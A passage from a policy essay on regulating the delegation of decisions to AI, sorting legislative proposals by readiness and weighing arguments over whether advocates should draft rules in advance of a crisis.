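- **Adjustable parts.** The Kigali amendment gave rich countries cuts from 2019, while most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and a group including India in 2028.
- **Existing enforcement.** The Montreal Protocol already had regular meetings, reporting rules and a fund to help poorer countries.

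Governments reached the Kigali agreement without a disaster to prompt them. It is good evidence that a draft prepared in advance saves time once governments are willing to act, but poor evidence about what a draft achieves in a crisis. Its supporters also had a successful treaty to amend. No such treaty exists for AI delegation, so a national benefits law or a bank supervisor's rulebook is a more realistic place to start.

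### Which proposals are ready

A proposal is ready if a legislator could introduce it next week, which means it specifies who must do what and how compliance would be checked. The table sorts the main proposals for AI delegation by that test, though the sorting is a matter of judgement.

| Proposal | Existing text | What it still lacks | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who understand the system's output, weigh other evidence and can change the decision | California's privacy rules | Cover for public bodies | Ready |
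| A check against the underlying evidence before anyone acts on an AI's recommendation | California's No Robo Bosses Act | Wording for benefits and loans | Ready |
| Notice, an explanation and human review on request | Colorado's 2026 law | Help for people who don't know their decision is wrong | Ready |
| A named senior manager who answers for the risk | British supervisors' 2019 climate expectations | A version for AI | Ready for banks |
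| A minimum number of staff who regularly decide cases without AI | None | The number and a budget | Nearly ready |
| Planted-error tests with a threshold | None | Sampling rules and a pass mark | Nearly ready |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | General wording in the EU AI Act | A test of whether the oversight works | A slogan until standards define it |
| Progressive taxes on AI revenue | None | A way to separate AI revenue from other revenue | Slogan |
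| Limits on AI ownership of assets | None | A definition of ownership by an AI | Slogan |

The proposals that are ready mostly protect individuals from bad decisions. The two that would keep an office able to work without AI still need a few pages of drafting, which a union or an audit office could do before anything goes wrong.

### The dispute over wake-up calls

Advocates disagree about how much to plan around a crisis. Anton Leicht, an AI policy specialist, complains that campaigners defend unpopular proposals by promising that some future shock will make them popular. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that they rarely say which shock they expect or how it would lead to their policy.

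Leicht gives several reasons to doubt that a useful shock will come. Near-misses seldom make headlines. Job losses may appear only as slightly fewer vacancies each year, so people trying to influence these slow effects "might not get a better policy window than today". Investigators may trace harm to AI only after attention has moved on. For example, a cyberattack that used AI could look like the work of an unusually capable gang, and governments would respond by tightening network security.

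He also worries that the first shock will concern the wrong subject and that politicians will then settle into positions they won't revisit. He compares this to the Maginot Line. France built it to stop a German invasion like that of the First World War, but in 1940 the German army went around it.

Most of the bills that followed the Hugging Face attack dealt with hacking and control of advanced models, which partly supports him. But California restricted firing by AI in the same month as it passed its laws on AI auditing, so the attack did not determine the whole legislative agenda. O'Donovan found that policy windows tend to open after several similar events, which also counts against the idea that advocates get only one chance.

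One of Leicht's warnings is less worrying in the case of AI delegation. He expects a wave of layoffs to bring unions and employers into the debate in place of today's AI policy groups. Those groups would lose influence, but a caseworkers' union would probably advocate better for the housing office than they do.

The Substack writer gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the content of crisis laws comes almost entirely from existing proposals and trusted relationships. The 2008 bank rescue began with a three-page Treasury draft written months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Gabsherm advises advocates to write proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, circulate them early and get to know the legislative staff who draft bills.

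Gabsherm acknowledges that the successful drafts came through relationships inside government, so these examples show less about what outsiders can achieve. The examples are also all successes, and nobody has counted the drafts that went unused during a crisis.

Leicht also wants better preparation, including more capacity to trace harm to AI and broader alliances. The sharper disagreement is over what to do when a window opens early. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that safety groups used the attention after ChatGPT's release to push for binding rules too soon. In Leicht's view, the costs of such rules come at once and the benefits later, and some warnings, such as those about AI-assisted pathogens, went beyond the evidence and damaged the groups' credibility. He would have focused on building institutions like the AI safety institutes, which met less resistance.

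Institutions have proved fragile as well. Britain narrowed its institute's purpose within two years, and gabsherm reports that the American one also lost part of its mission. Leicht's argument is weaker for AI delegation than for future catastrophes, because offices already use these systems and each year leaves fewer offices without AI for comparison. A modest binding rule, such as a duty to run and publish the tests, would be worth seeking early.

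### Objections to using a crisis

Some people find it distasteful to prepare for a disaster that would help their cause. A union that has already drafted a staffing rule, for example, stands to gain if an outage leaves tenants without rent money. The usual reply is that preparing a remedy does not cause the harm, and that victims are worse off if nobody has one ready. This reply holds only if the union publishes what it knows straight away and keeps asking for the rule without waiting for an outage. It should also use the victims' stories only to support a rule that would have helped them, such as the staffing rule but not a ban on superintelligence.

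Even then, the objection has some force, because people who believe that only a disaster will work may neglect an upcoming budget round or contract renewal.

The other danger is moving too quickly. Signé notes that a window can close before there is enough evidence for a workable solution, which tempts advocates to push through whatever is available. The Treasury's three-page draft of 2008 would have barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions, and Congress had to add oversight within two weeks. Preparing a draft early helps only if critics have had time to challenge it.

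An expiry date in a law offers some protection. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001, but made several of its powers temporary. When some came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, Congress ended that practice. The protection worked slowly, because legislators had renewed the powers several times before then.

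Expiry dates threaten good rules too. If a staffing rule lapsed every five years, software suppliers and finance ministries would get a regular chance to be rid of it without a repeal. The Climate Change Act reduces this risk by requiring a new vote on each carbon budget while keeping the 2050 target in force unless Parliament changes it. Ministers can propose a different percentage for the target only after taking the Committee's advice, and usually only if climate science or international policy has changed significantly. A law on AI delegation could similarly require a vote on the pass mark every five years but make the duty to run the tests permanent.
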